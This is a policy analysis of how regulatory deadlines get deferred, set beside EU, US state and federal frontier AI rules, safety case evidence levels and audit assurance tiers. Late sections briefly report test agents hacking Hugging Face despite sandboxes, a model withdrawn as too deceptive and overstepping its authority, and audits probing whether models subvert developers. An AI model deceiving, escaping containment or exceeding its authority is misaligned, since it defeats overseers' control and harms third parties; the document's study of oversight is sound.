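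Critical use exemptions from the methyl bromide ban were large at first. According to EPA's *2010 Critical Use Exemption Nominations from the Phaseout of Methyl Bromide*, the United States asked for 39 per cent of its 1991 level for 2005, and the treaty's members approved 37 per cent. The treaty had capped production at 30 per cent in the two years before, so approved use in the first year of the ban was higher than the earlier production cap, though part of the supply came from existing stocks.

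Each approval lasted one year. American users applied to the EPA, the government chose which requests to put forward, an expert panel reviewed them and the treaty's members decided. A round could take up to three years, according to EPA's *Critical Use Exemption Information*. Applicants had to show that no feasible alternative existed and that they were trying to develop one. By 2009 the American request had fallen to 19.5 per cent and the approved amount to 16.7 per cent. The last allowance, for 2016, was below 1 per cent.

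The treaty's members cut each request from 2005 to 2009 by only 5 to 14 per cent, so most of the decline came from the United States asking for less. Growers may have expected a refusal, or they may have found alternatives. The treaty separately exempts use of the same chemical for quarantine and pre-shipment fumigation (EPA, 2015), which gives a rough way to tell. Nobody has to justify that exemption every year, and world use under it has stayed at roughly 10,000 tonnes a year. This suggests that the yearly applications mattered, though importing countries often require fumigation, which makes it harder for exporters to switch.

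### Small refineries that keep reapplying

Yearly applications have not had the same effect on American biofuel rules. Since 2005 the Renewable Fuel Standard has required refiners to blend fuels such as ethanol into petrol and diesel, or to buy credits from companies that blend more than required. Congress exempted small refineries until 2011. After that, a refinery could ask the EPA to extend its exemption if complying would cause it "disproportionate economic hardship".

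In *HollyFrontier* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled by six votes to three that a refinery could get an "extension" of its exemption even after the exemption had lapsed. It reasoned that people often ask for an extension after a deadline has passed, such as a student with a late essay. Refineries that had once complied could therefore become exempt again. Under the lower court's ruling, which the Supreme Court rejected, a refinery that complied for a single year would have lost its eligibility for good, so the exempt group could only have shrunk.

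The EPA tried to end most of the relief in 2022 by rejecting dozens of petitions, arguing that small refineries recover the cost of credits through fuel prices. A federal court overturned most of the rejections in 2024. The agency then decided 175 petitions and granted 140 of them in full or in part (EPA, 2025). In August 2026 it exempted 29 of the 34 refineries that had applied for 2025 (EPA, 2026). KSCJ, an Iowa radio station, reported that this was the highest level since 2017 (*Grassley says EPA actions on ethanol recognize the importance of biofuels*, 2026).

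The exemptions covered 1.76 billion credits. At that day's ethanol credit price of $2.07, reported in BIC Magazine's *EPA grants 1.76 billion biofuel exemptions, weighs shifting obligations to larger refiners*, they would be worth about $3.6 billion, or $125 million per refinery. The estimate is rough because credits for other fuels have different prices, but it shows why refineries keep applying. Marathon and Chevron own some of the exempt refineries. The lead rules' limit on an owner's total capacity would have excluded companies of that size.

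The test applicants must pass probably explains much of the contrast with methyl bromide. A strawberry grower had to show that no alternative existed, which became harder as alternatives improved. A refinery has to show hardship, which can recur whenever credits are expensive or profits are low. It doesn't have to do anything during an exempt year to make compliance easier the next year.

### Old power plants that never had to apply

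Owners of the exempt coal plants did not have to apply for anything, and kept their exemption until they modified a plant. In 2003 the EPA tried to settle the dispute over what counted as a modification. Its rule favoured the owners by treating many projects as routine if they cost no more than 20 per cent of the unit's value. A federal court struck down the rule in 2006.

In 2010, generating units that had started running by 1978 produced about 45 per cent of the country's fossil-fuel electricity and about 75 per cent of the resulting sulphur dioxide. Congress had already reduced the damage in 1990 by capping total sulphur dioxide from power plants, old and new, with tradable allowances. The exemption survived, but it was worth less because an old plant now had to hold an allowance for every ton it emitted.

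### Who has to act

When a deferral has an end date, the exempt firms have to persuade the government to extend it. In *Temporary Legislation* (2007), the legal scholar Jacob Gersen argued that laws with an end date suit new and poorly understood risks, because legislators have to decide again when they know more. He also pointed out that temporary and permanent laws divide the work of lawmaking differently. A permanent law stays in force until its opponents win a vote to repeal it, but supporters of a temporary law have to win another vote to keep it.

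A deferral is harder to renew when several bodies have to agree. Suppose the House, the Senate and the president each independently had a 0.8 probability of supporting another year's deferral. The probability that all three would agree is 0.8³, or about 0.51. If each renewal had that chance, a one-year deferral would last about two years on average, compared with five years if one agency with the same 0.8 probability could renew it alone. In the earlier example, a renewable deferral broke even at about two years.

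Real politicians are less independent than this. Leaders can also put many renewals into one must-pass bill, so nobody votes on them separately. The US Congress created a temporary tax credit for business research in 1981, extended it more than a dozen times, and made it permanent in 2015. Another legal scholar, Rebecca Kysar, argues that expiry dates in tax law make lobbying worse, because companies have to return for each renewal and politicians can collect donations each time. The small-company audit exemption fits her account fairly well, since its supporters could ask again at each extension.

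### Comparing the cases

The table scores twelve cases on six possible causes. Many of the scores are judgements, especially "partly".

| Case | Who could extend the relief | Exempt group organised | Compliant firms lost by delay | Progress public | Interim duty | Closed to newcomers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train control | Congress | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Ended 5 years late |
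| Lead limits for small refiners | EPA | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Yes | Yes | Ended 9 months late |
| Methyl bromide, critical uses | Treaty members, yearly | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | No | Shrank below 1% in the US |
| Biofuel rules for small refineries | EPA, yearly | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | Partly | Lasted |
| Old power plants | No action needed | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | Yes | Lasted |
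| Small-company audits | SEC, then Congress | Yes | No | No | Yes | No | Became permanent |
| Bank capital, 2010 package | Lawmakers or regulators in each country | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | Ended on time |
| EU trading-risk rules | European Commission | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | No | Relief runs to 2030 |
| US exhaust limits of 1970 | EPA once, then Congress | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | Ended 5–6 years late, one limit relaxed |
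| Offshore safety cases | Ministers | Yes | Unclear | Partly | Yes | Yes | Ended on time |
| EU chemical registration | EU lawmakers | Yes | Unclear | Partly | Yes | Partly | Ended on time |
| EU medical devices | EU lawmakers | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Extended to 2027–28 |

Relief seems somewhat more likely to last when it can continue, at least at first, without a new law or a vote of treaty members. It could do so in four of the five cases where relief has lasted or is still running, compared with three of the seven where it ended or shrank (the lead limits, the offshore rules and the American exhaust limits). In the lead case, the EPA decided not to continue the relief only days before the deadline.

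The ability to organise may matter a great deal, but these cases cannot show whether it does, because every exempt group was organised. Groups that never asked for relief probably left little trace in official records.

Interim duties were almost as common, but they existed in several cases where relief lasted, so having one is evidently not enough to end a deferral. How much the duty leaves for firms to do seems more important. By the end of 2018 the railroads had spent many billions of dollars buying and installing their equipment, so cancelling the requirement would have saved them much less than in 2015. Small companies, by contrast, had never paid for an attestation and could still avoid the whole cost.

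Rivals who lose by a delay can be useful allies for a regulator, as the large refiners were in 1982. Biofuel exemptions cost rival refiners little for most of the program's history, so they are a weaker counterexample than they seem. The EPA explains that before 2020 an exemption reduced the total amount of biofuel the industry had to use, so the losses fell on farmers and ethanol producers. The agency now adds expected exemptions to other refiners' obligations. It proposed in October 2026 to do the same for the latest shortfall, according to BIC Magazine's *EPA proposes full reallocation of refinery biofuel exemptions* (2026).

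Large oil companies have since backed a bill that would limit the exemptions. Wallace reports in *Oil and ethanol producers unite in push for year-round E15* that the House passed it by 218 to 203 in May 2026. Their support is partly a bargain, since the bill also allows year-round sales of petrol with 15 per cent ethanol. Ethanol producers were still pressing Congress for a deal on 3 December, according to AgWired's *Ethanol Stakeholders Push Congress for E15* (2026).

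Public reporting matches the results more closely than any other column in the table, but the direction of causation is uncertain. The FRA could publish progress because it could count miles of track. A refinery that claims hardship has no similar measure of how close it is to complying, which may itself be why the relief continues.

Closing a deferral to newcomers seems to do less to end it than one might expect. The old power plants were a closed class and kept their exemption for decades, while the methyl bromide exemption shrank even though new applicants could ask for it. A closed class does limit how far relief can spread, which is useful even if the relief lasts. The audit exemption had no such limit and grew to cover some companies with floats of up to about nine times the original threshold.

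### How much twelve cases can show

Twelve selected cases can suggest causes but cannot establish them. The pattern in the second column could easily be luck, because a split at least that lopsided would arise about one time in four even if it made no difference who could extend the relief. American regulators could have changed the bank capital schedule without Congress, so it could be counted as agency-controlled, which raises the figure to about two in five. Both calculations assume a random sample of deferrals, but these are well-known cases with clear outcomes.

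Legislators may also write strict conditions mainly when they already intend a deferral to end. Congress imposed stricter conditions on the railroads in 2015 than the SEC ever did on small companies, but a derailment in Philadelphia had killed eight people that May, and a missing audit rarely leads to that kind of event. Public anger about crashes could explain both the strict conditions and the deferral's successful ending.

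Falling costs may also help explain why some deferrals end, but they aren't always enough. Trading made the lead limits cheaper to meet, and growers found substitutes for methyl bromide. Auditing also became cheaper after 2007, yet Congress made the audit exemption permanent in 2010.

Medical devices do not fit the pattern well. The EU needed a new law to extend that deferral, and it quickly passed one to keep hospitals supplied. Requiring new legislation does little to prevent an extension when all the legislators are more worried about enforcing the deadline than about postponing it.

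## How have AI rules staged their demands, and have the dates held?

The European Union postponed its largest group of AI duties, which had not yet begun, by 12 to 16 months, but its duties for general-purpose models started on time. In the United States, legislators have scheduled the most demanding duty, an independent audit, to start later than the rest. California removed the audit requirement from its bill before the bill passed, and Illinois will require an audit from January 2028.

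### How the EU's timetable changed

The EU's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Its largest group of duties covers "high-risk" systems. Some systems are high-risk because of what they are used for, such as ranking job applicants or deciding who gets credit. Others are safety components of products that already need outside approval, such as lifts and medical devices. Providers of both kinds must manage risks, keep technical documentation and make human oversight possible.

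The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed part of the timetable.

| Duty | Original start | Start after the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on certain practices, such as social scoring | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged, with new bans on AI-made intimate images and child abuse material from 2 December 2026 |
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| General-purpose models released before August 2025 | 2 August 2027 | Unchanged |
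| Marking AI-generated content | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged for new systems, 2 December 2026 for existing ones |
| High-risk uses | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The regulation attributes the delay to late preparation by public bodies. The technical standards explaining how companies could comply were not ready, and member states had been slow to set up supervisors and a system for approving assessors. The SEC gave similar reasons for most of its extensions for small companies. The EU's dates were in legislation, so only a new law could move them, but lawmakers passed one less than eight months after the European Commission proposed it. The medical devices extension had also needed a new law, and in both cases this requirement did little to prevent delay.

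The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first high-risk duties were due to start. A company that had prepared for August had already done work that its rivals could put off for another 16 months. Once the Commission published its proposal, companies had good reason to slow their preparations, even though the August date was still law.

The amendment also tries to increase the supply of assessors. For 18 months, organisations that already assess products such as medical devices may, under certain conditions, assess the AI in them without separate approval under the AI Act. That period ends in January 2028, about six months before the duties for those products begin, so it will mainly help manufacturers that seek an assessment early, unless the organisations use the time to get full approval.

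### A trigger that became a fixed date

The Commission had originally proposed, in November 2025, that the high-risk duties start once it had confirmed that standards or other adequate guidance were available. Companies would then have had six months to comply for high-risk uses and 12 months for high-risk products. If the Commission never confirmed this, the duties would have started anyway on two backstop dates, 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

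Parliament and the member states dropped the trigger and made the backstop dates the fixed start dates. The longest possible delay stayed the same, because the trigger could only have made the duties start earlier. For example, if the Commission had confirmed on 1 February 2027 that the standards were ready, the duties for high-risk uses would have started on 1 August, four months earlier than they now will.

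Although that chance of an earlier start is gone, companies know the date more than a year ahead. The Commission also doesn't have to decide whether the standards are good enough, a decision companies would probably have lobbied it to delay. The European Union asks the Commission to have the supporting material ready in time, citing legal certainty and the need to avoid further delays.

The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on how providers should monitor high-risk systems after sale, only three months before the first of those duties apply. If the guidance or the standards are late again, companies will be able to repeat the argument that won them more time in 2026.

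The amendment changed the content of the duties as well as their dates. By August 2027 the Commission must specify where existing product laws already give equal protection, so that companies can skip the matching AI Act requirement. Machinery has moved out of the main high-risk regime, and the Commission must write equivalent requirements into the machinery law by August 2028. Under the regulation, these changes must not reduce protection. But the EU's trading-risk rules for banks, which it postponed twice, are due to start in January 2027 with their increases in capital requirements cancelled out. Readers therefore cannot tell from the start date alone whether the AI rules are still as strict.

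### High-risk systems already on the market

A high-risk system put on the market before its start date is exempt from the new duties unless its design later changes significantly. The original Act included this exemption, and the amendment expands it in two ways.

The cut-off for the exemption has moved with the start dates. A tool for ranking job applicants that first went on sale in November 2026 would have been too late under the original timetable but now qualifies. The amendment also explains that the exemption covers a type and model of system rather than individual copies. If a company sells one copy of its tool in November 2027, it can still sell new copies of the same design in 2030 without extra certification. Kaplow's warning about combining a delay with grandfathering applies here, because companies have an extra 16 months to launch exempt products.

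For private users the exemption has no end date and ends only if the provider significantly changes the design. The provider decides whether to do that, as the owners of old American coal plants decided when to modify them. Software usually changes faster than a power plant, so this exemption will probably end sooner. For example, a hiring tool built on another company's model may need a redesign when that model is withdrawn. But the rule also gives providers a reason to avoid major improvements, including ones that would make the system safer, and providers and regulators may argue for years over what counts as "significant".

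Providers and users of systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design changes. The amendment postponed the original start date but kept this deadline, so the longest exemption for these systems fell from four years to two years and eight months.

### Why the general-purpose dates held

The amendment does not defer the duties on general-purpose models, as Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* (2026) points out. These duties matter most for frontier developers. Every provider must document its models, and providers of the most capable models must also test them, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model is among the most capable if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

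The EU required providers to comply from August 2025 but did not allow the Commission to fine them until August 2026. This gave the companies and the Commission's AI Office a year to work out what the rules required.

The code of practice, which explains how providers can comply with the general-purpose duties, was also late. The Act called for it by 2 May 2025, but the Commission published it on 10 July, about three weeks before the duties began. The Commission kept the August start date despite calls from industry for a pause.

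Several differences could explain why late standards delayed the high-risk duties but a late code did not delay the general-purpose ones. Only a few companies make the most capable models, whereas thousands may sell or use high-risk systems. A provider could also meet the general-purpose duties in its own way, without a certificate from an outside assessor. And because there were no fines in the first year, an imperfect start was less risky. The EU might have postponed both sets of duties if both had carried immediate fines.

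### California's audit duty disappears

California has twice considered requiring yearly independent audits of frontier developers. SB 1047 would have required them from 2026, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. His administration then convened a group of experts, and a narrower bill, SB 53, followed.

In July 2025, a California Assembly committee added third-party audits to SB 53 and approved the bill over technology companies' objections (Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025)). From 1 January 2030, according to the California Legislature's analysis of that draft, an auditor would have reported each year on whether a large developer had substantially followed its own safety protocol.

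Legislators had removed the audit requirement by September. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the official analysis of the final version, lists this first among the changes made "to address opposition concerns". Those changes also raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Newsom signed the bill that month, and it took effect in January 2026.

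A start date more than four years away therefore did not make the audit acceptable to its opponents. It may even have made the audit easier for the bill's supporters to concede, since they would lose nothing before 2030 and nobody had hired an auditor. Congress was in a similar position in 2010, when it exempted small companies from an attestation they had never paid for.

New York's RAISE Act does not require an audit either. The version legislators passed in June 2025 would have taken effect 90 days after Governor Kathy Hochul signed it. She signed it that December, but amendments she had negotiated moved the start to 1 January 2027.

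### What Illinois requires in 2027 and in 2028

In July 2026, Illinois became the first state to enact an audit duty, through SB 315. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that California and New York have no equivalent. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* sets separate start dates for only three duties: the disclosure statement, the safety framework and the audit. The rest apply from 1 January 2027, when the Act takes effect.

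| Duty | Who must comply | Start |
|---|---|---|
| File a yearly statement naming the company's owners and contacts | Large developers | January 2027 |
| Publish a transparency report with each new model | All frontier developers | January 2027 |
| Report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | All frontier developers | January 2027 |
| Send the state summaries of any assessed risks from internal use, normally every three months | Large developers | January 2027 |
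| Protect whistleblowers | All frontier developers | January 2027 |
| Publish and follow a safety framework | Large developers | January 2028 |
| Hire an independent auditor every year | Large developers | January 2028, or 90 days after becoming large if later |

Lawyers have read the dates differently. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* (2026), written before the governor signed the bill, puts the transparency reports in 2028 along with the audit. The statute does not set that date for the reports, so the basic report is due from 2027. It is less clear when large developers must start including the required summary of risk assessments made under their safety frameworks, because Illinois does not require them to have a framework until 2028. The gap may matter little in practice, because California already requires large developers to publish a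 framework.

Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) says the wait until 2028 gives developers time to build compliance programmes. These developers need that time less than small American companies did in 2003, because they are few and rich, and California has required much of the same since 2026. The supply of auditors is harder to predict. An auditor needs technical expertise in frontier safety, and neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, which could rule out some of the people who know the subject best.

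The Illinois audit resembles the attestation that small companies were excused from. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the Act's section on frameworks, including the requirement that the developer follow its own framework, and assesses the developer's internal controls. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. If the auditor finds that the developer has ignored its framework, the attorney general can seek a penalty. The developer does not need a favourable report to release a model.

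The Illinois statute requires developers to hire an auditor every year from 2028 but does not say when the auditor must finish. The framework duty starts on the same day as the audit duty, so an auditor who starts work in January 2028 will have no earlier period of compliance with the statute to examine. The first useful reports may therefore not appear until late 2028 or 2029. The state agency must send legislators its first report, with any recommended changes to the law, by 1 January 2029, and may have very few audits to learn from.

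### A federal bill with higher tiers

The federal FRONTIER Act could replace these state schedules. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in the House on 23 July 2026 as H.R. 9925 (Digital Policy Alert, *Testing requirement in Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting*, 2026). Obernolte's office says the bill would create a uniform national standard and prevent a patchwork of state rules (*Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*). In September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* still listed the bill as pending before the Energy and Commerce Committee.

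The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has three tiers. A company enters the first by training a model with more than 10^26 operations, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office. To enter either of the upper two, the Act requires a company to pass that tier's thresholds for both revenue and AI spending over the previous 36 months.

| Tier | Revenue over 36 months | AI spending over 36 months | Who checks the company |
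|---|---|---|---|
| Large | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | An independent auditor, every year |
| Very large | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | The same auditor's check, and an assessment by a licensed organisation |

The federal bill's spending test covers some companies that the Illinois law would miss. A laboratory that spent $2 billion on AI over three years and earned $100 million a year would fall below the $500 million revenue threshold in Illinois but count as large under the federal bill. This difference is sensible because a company can train a dangerous model long before it has many customers.

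Large developers would have to publish a framework and hire an auditor within a year of the bill's enactment, or within 90 days of entering the tier if that is later. The Commerce Department would have 180 days to write the rules on frameworks and on licensing assessors. If the bill became law on 1 March 2027, the rules would be due by late August 2027, and the framework and audit duties would start by 1 March 2028. Under the bill's text, those duties would start on schedule even if the rules were late, which would leave developers less time to prepare.

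In that example, a federal law that overrode the Illinois audit when enacted would give developers two more months. If Congress passed the bill in 2028 instead, it might suspend an audit that had already started and replace it with one due a year later. The Illinois law reduces this risk by letting developers comply through an equivalent federal law that also requires audits, but the state cannot stop Congress from overriding the state's requirement.

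The Commerce Department may raise the bill's thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, and must consider doing so at least every two years, but it cannot lower them. Raising them could correct for inflation, which the SEC failed to do for its $700 million threshold. But developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computing power. The department is supposed to take this into account, yet if dangerous models became possible below 10^26 operations, only Congress could extend the law to cover them. California also dropped its attorney general's power to adjust who is covered, but it requires a yearly report to legislators on whether the definitions still fit.

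### A company can rewrite its own policy

AI companies have also set staged requirements for themselves, generally triggered by what a model can do. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, required stronger safeguards as the company's models reached more dangerous capabilities. Anthropic promised to pause if it did not have the safeguards in time.

A new version, in effect from 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. That month, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The company now relies more on published safety roadmaps and regular reports on its models' risks.

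Anthropic argued that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the world might be less safe. It also said one company could not achieve some of the strongest safeguards alone, and that the science of testing was often too weak to show whether a model had crossed a threshold. Critics replied that a promise to pause matters most when it is hard to keep, and that Anthropic had withdrawn its promise as that time approached. Chris Painter of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, worried that without firm thresholds the danger could grow gradually and never reach a point that forced a decision.

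Anthropic's argument about competitors has some merit, as did the EU's when it delayed its trading-risk rules to wait for the United States, but both have the same weakness. If every developer will pause only when it is clearly ahead, none will pause in a close race. The problem with testing is a better reason to change how the thresholds work than to remove the consequence of crossing them.

The Illinois law would not have prevented the change. From 2028 a large developer must follow its published framework, which makes promises that were only company policy legally binding. But the developer can rewrite the framework at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days, so a company that expects to break a promise can remove it first.

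### Does any of these laws require a safety case?

None of the state laws requires a safety case. They require developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risk and to summarise what they found. A developer can do both without arguing that a particular model is acceptably safe, and nobody has to accept its conclusions before release. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Illinois audit as a move from disclosure to independent verification. The audit does require more evidence, but the auditor verifies that a company followed its framework and does not decide whether the framework is good enough.

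The EU comes closer to a safety case mandate through its code of practice for general-purpose models. Developers that sign the code's safety chapter agree to give the AI Office a report explaining why a model's systemic risks are acceptable, which is much of what a safety case does. But signing is voluntary, and developers can try to show that they comply with the AI Act in another way. The 2026 amendment also removed the Commission's power to make the code apply to everyone by approving it through a formal legal act.

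For very large developers, the FRONTIER Act would go further than the state laws by requiring a licensed assessor to judge whether a company's framework and safeguards were adequate, not just whether the company followed them. The standard is fairly loose, because it requires only that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. If an assessor multiplied probabilities by amounts, a model with $50 billion of expected benefits could pass despite a 1 per cent chance of causing $1 trillion of damage.

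The bill would, however, allow the required proof to become stronger over time without a new date. Each assessor would need a government-approved plan for its tests and methods, including how it would keep them up to date. The Commerce Department would have to revoke an assessor's licence if advances in AI made those methods obsolete.

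## What would rising evidence requirements for AI safety cases consist of?

A law that requires "stronger evidence" every two years has to specify what gets stronger. Legislators could strengthen at least six parts of a safety case requirement: the scope of the claim, the type of evidence, the assessor's access, the assessor's independence, the treatment of evidence against the claim, and the power to refuse.

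### One claim at three levels of proof

Suppose a developer claims that its model cannot give serious help with a cyberattack. A hypothetical law might raise the evidence required for this claim in three steps.

| | Basic | Intermediate | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope of the claim | The public chat service | Every product that uses the model | Also the company's own use, and versions still in training |
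| Type of evidence | Results on standard hacking tests | Attempts by skilled attackers, and an argument for why these predict real attacks | Also training records, and monitoring after release |
| Assessor's access | The model, through the same connection as customers | Also logs, staff and a version without safeguards | All models, training data and internal messages about safety |
| Independence | Developer chooses and pays the assessor | Developer chooses from an approved list | Public body chooses and pays |
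| Counter-evidence | Developer lists known failures | A separate team argues against the case, and the developer must answer | Assessor also looks for failures, and serious new ones suspend acceptance |
| Power to refuse | None, but the assessor publishes a report | Can block release | Can also stop training or internal use |

Suppose that, at the basic level, the assessor has the model try to break into a test network 100 times, and it fails every time. A model that succeeds in 3 per cent of attempts would still produce this result about one time in twenty. A criminal who made 100 attempts with such a model would have about a 95 per cent chance of getting in.

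More testing helps less than one might expect. Suppose the law aims to keep a criminal who makes 1,000 attempts from having more than a 5 per cent chance of succeeding even once. To show this with 95 per cent confidence, the assessor would need to see about 58,000 failed attempts in a row, even if every attempt is independent and the test network closely resembles real ones.

At the intermediate level, an argument can replace most of those tests. If the developer can show that its monitoring cuts off any attacker after ten attempts, about 600 failed attempts in a row support the same conclusion. But the case then depends on the monitoring, and the assessor has to find out whether a criminal could open another account. That requires logs and conversations with staff, so a law that requires a more demanding type of evidence usually has to give the assessor more access too.

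Developers of the strongest models would probably need an argument about safeguards anyway. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in November that the company's recent models have shown "transformative capabilities" in cybersecurity, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026). A claim that such a model is unable to help would fail at the basic level.

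The strict level also covers attacks that models carry out without a customer asking for them. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A safety case limited to the public chat service would not have covered that attack. OpenAI has since concluded that it cannot rely on sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) alone to contain its models, and it now monitors every internal use in which a model can operate other software.

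### Four levels of assurance for auditors

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) offers the most developed scale for grading this kind of scrutiny. Its four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) describe how confident an auditor can be in a conclusion about a frontier developer. Each level includes the access of the levels above it in the table, and the last column gives the paper's January 2026 estimate of when audits at that level would be possible.

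| Level | Duration | Main access | What the auditor can detect | What the auditor can miss | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system through an outside connection, and a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal | Abilities that only skilled testers can draw out, and any deliberate concealment | Now |
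| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some of the model's internals, samples of training logs, safety cases, staff interviews | Careless practices and selective reporting of good results | Problems outside the sampled areas, and sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models and training data, and any process or decision | Most concealment, and large undisclosed training runs | Very sophisticated deception, and tampered hardware | Possibly early 2027, with heavy investment |
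| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware inspections, unannounced visits | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new ways of evading the checks | Possibly late 2027, with heavy investment |

The paper's example of an AAL-1 conclusion, from a three-week test, is "we found no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks". AAL-1 is close to the basic level in the invented law and relies heavily on what the company tells the auditor. At AAL-2, the auditor repeats some of the company's own tests, checks that the model under audit is the one customers use, and verifies most or all of the safety case. The paper compares AAL-4 to the verification of arms control treaties and suggests it might eventually support an agreement between the United States and China.

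One proposal recommends that audits of frontier AI begin at AAL-1 and that the leading companies move up to AAL-2 soon. For the two highest levels, it recommends research and early trials, starting with AAL-3. It also calls for a body modelled on the PCAOB, which oversees American auditors, to set standards and remove auditors who do poor work.

A law could adopt these levels as steps, but it would also need a safety standard. The levels measure confidence in a conclusion, and an auditor could be highly confident that a company's safeguards are poor. Audit findings also go out of date quickly. Brundage and colleagues want each audit to list its assumptions and lapse automatically when one no longer holds, which suits a model that changes every few weeks better than a yearly certificate does.

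OpenAI has begun something that looks roughly like AAL-2. According to the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, it signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people work inside the company for four months. They will test four claims, including that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' intentions and that the reasoning behind any subversion would be detectable.

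OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. The blogger welcomed the agreements but thought they fell short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September.

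Cost is a weak reason to defer such audits. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with great uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. For a company at the $500 million annual revenue threshold used in California and Illinois, $1 million is 0.2 per cent of revenue. Small American companies had a much better argument that attestation was too expensive. The stronger reasons for delay are that few auditors are qualified and nobody has yet worked out how to do an AAL-3 or AAL-4 audit.

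### From notifying a regulator to asking permission

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes requirements for frontier training runs that could tighten in stages. At first, a developer would notify the government before starting a run. As models became more capable, the government might also require a risk assessment, such as a structured case that the run is acceptably safe. The developer would describe the capabilities it expects, its security and its testing plans. Eventually it might need approval, which the government could refuse, before starting a run, as with rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments.

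Belfield describes a similar path for releasing models. Developers would share their own test results, then independent bodies would run the tests, and finally regulators might decide whether to authorise the release. A dissatisfied regulator could require more tests, stronger safeguards or further training. To enforce all this, he suggests that governments allow only compliant companies to accumulate large numbers of advanced chips.

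When the requirement moves from risk assessment to approval, a slow regulator starts to delay developers. A developer can train its model while an official spends six months reading its risk assessment, but if it needs approval it has to wait, which gives it good reason to lobby against the requirement. Britain's offshore regulator reduced this problem by hiring many of its inspectors before the safety cases arrived.

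Belfield thinks the extra work would be modest because companies already assess risks when they plan a run, and only a few companies do such runs, once or twice a year. But the pace has increased since he wrote. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model was too deceptive and exceeded its authority. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi points out that this was less than a month after GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI hoped to run more reinforcement learning on the same base model. If each of those runs needed approval, one company could send a regulator many safety cases a year.

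Approval before training has a more basic limit, because nobody can test a model that does not exist yet. Belfield notes that we often learn what a model can do only after training, or even after release. Before training, a developer therefore cannot prove that its model will be unable to help with a cyberattack, but it can show how it will contain the model, when it will run tests, and which results would make it stop.

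OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines apply before a reinforcement learning run continues, when there is already a model to test. They are slightly weaker than a safety case requirement, because OpenAI would require only "structured safety documentation" and describes a safety case as the ideal form of that documentation.

The guidelines are more specific about counter-evidence. According to 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report, someone from another team looks for flaws in the case and writes a dissent report with a separate risk estimate, and the training team has to respond. If a new finding, such as a security flaw, undermines the case, OpenAI must be ready to pause all affected runs immediately. This roughly matches the intermediate level for counter-evidence, plus part of the strict level. But The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that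 the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of models inside the company or by customers. thezvi doubted they would be enough but thought they would be "miles ahead" of current practice if fully implemented.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, outlined legislation that would require independent testing and auditing. According to a Japanese news report, *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (Mynavi News, 2026), the government could block a model's release, or its training and use inside the company, if the model posed an unacceptable risk. Developers would also have to wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successor, and the regulator could extend that period. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version of this wait on its own models.

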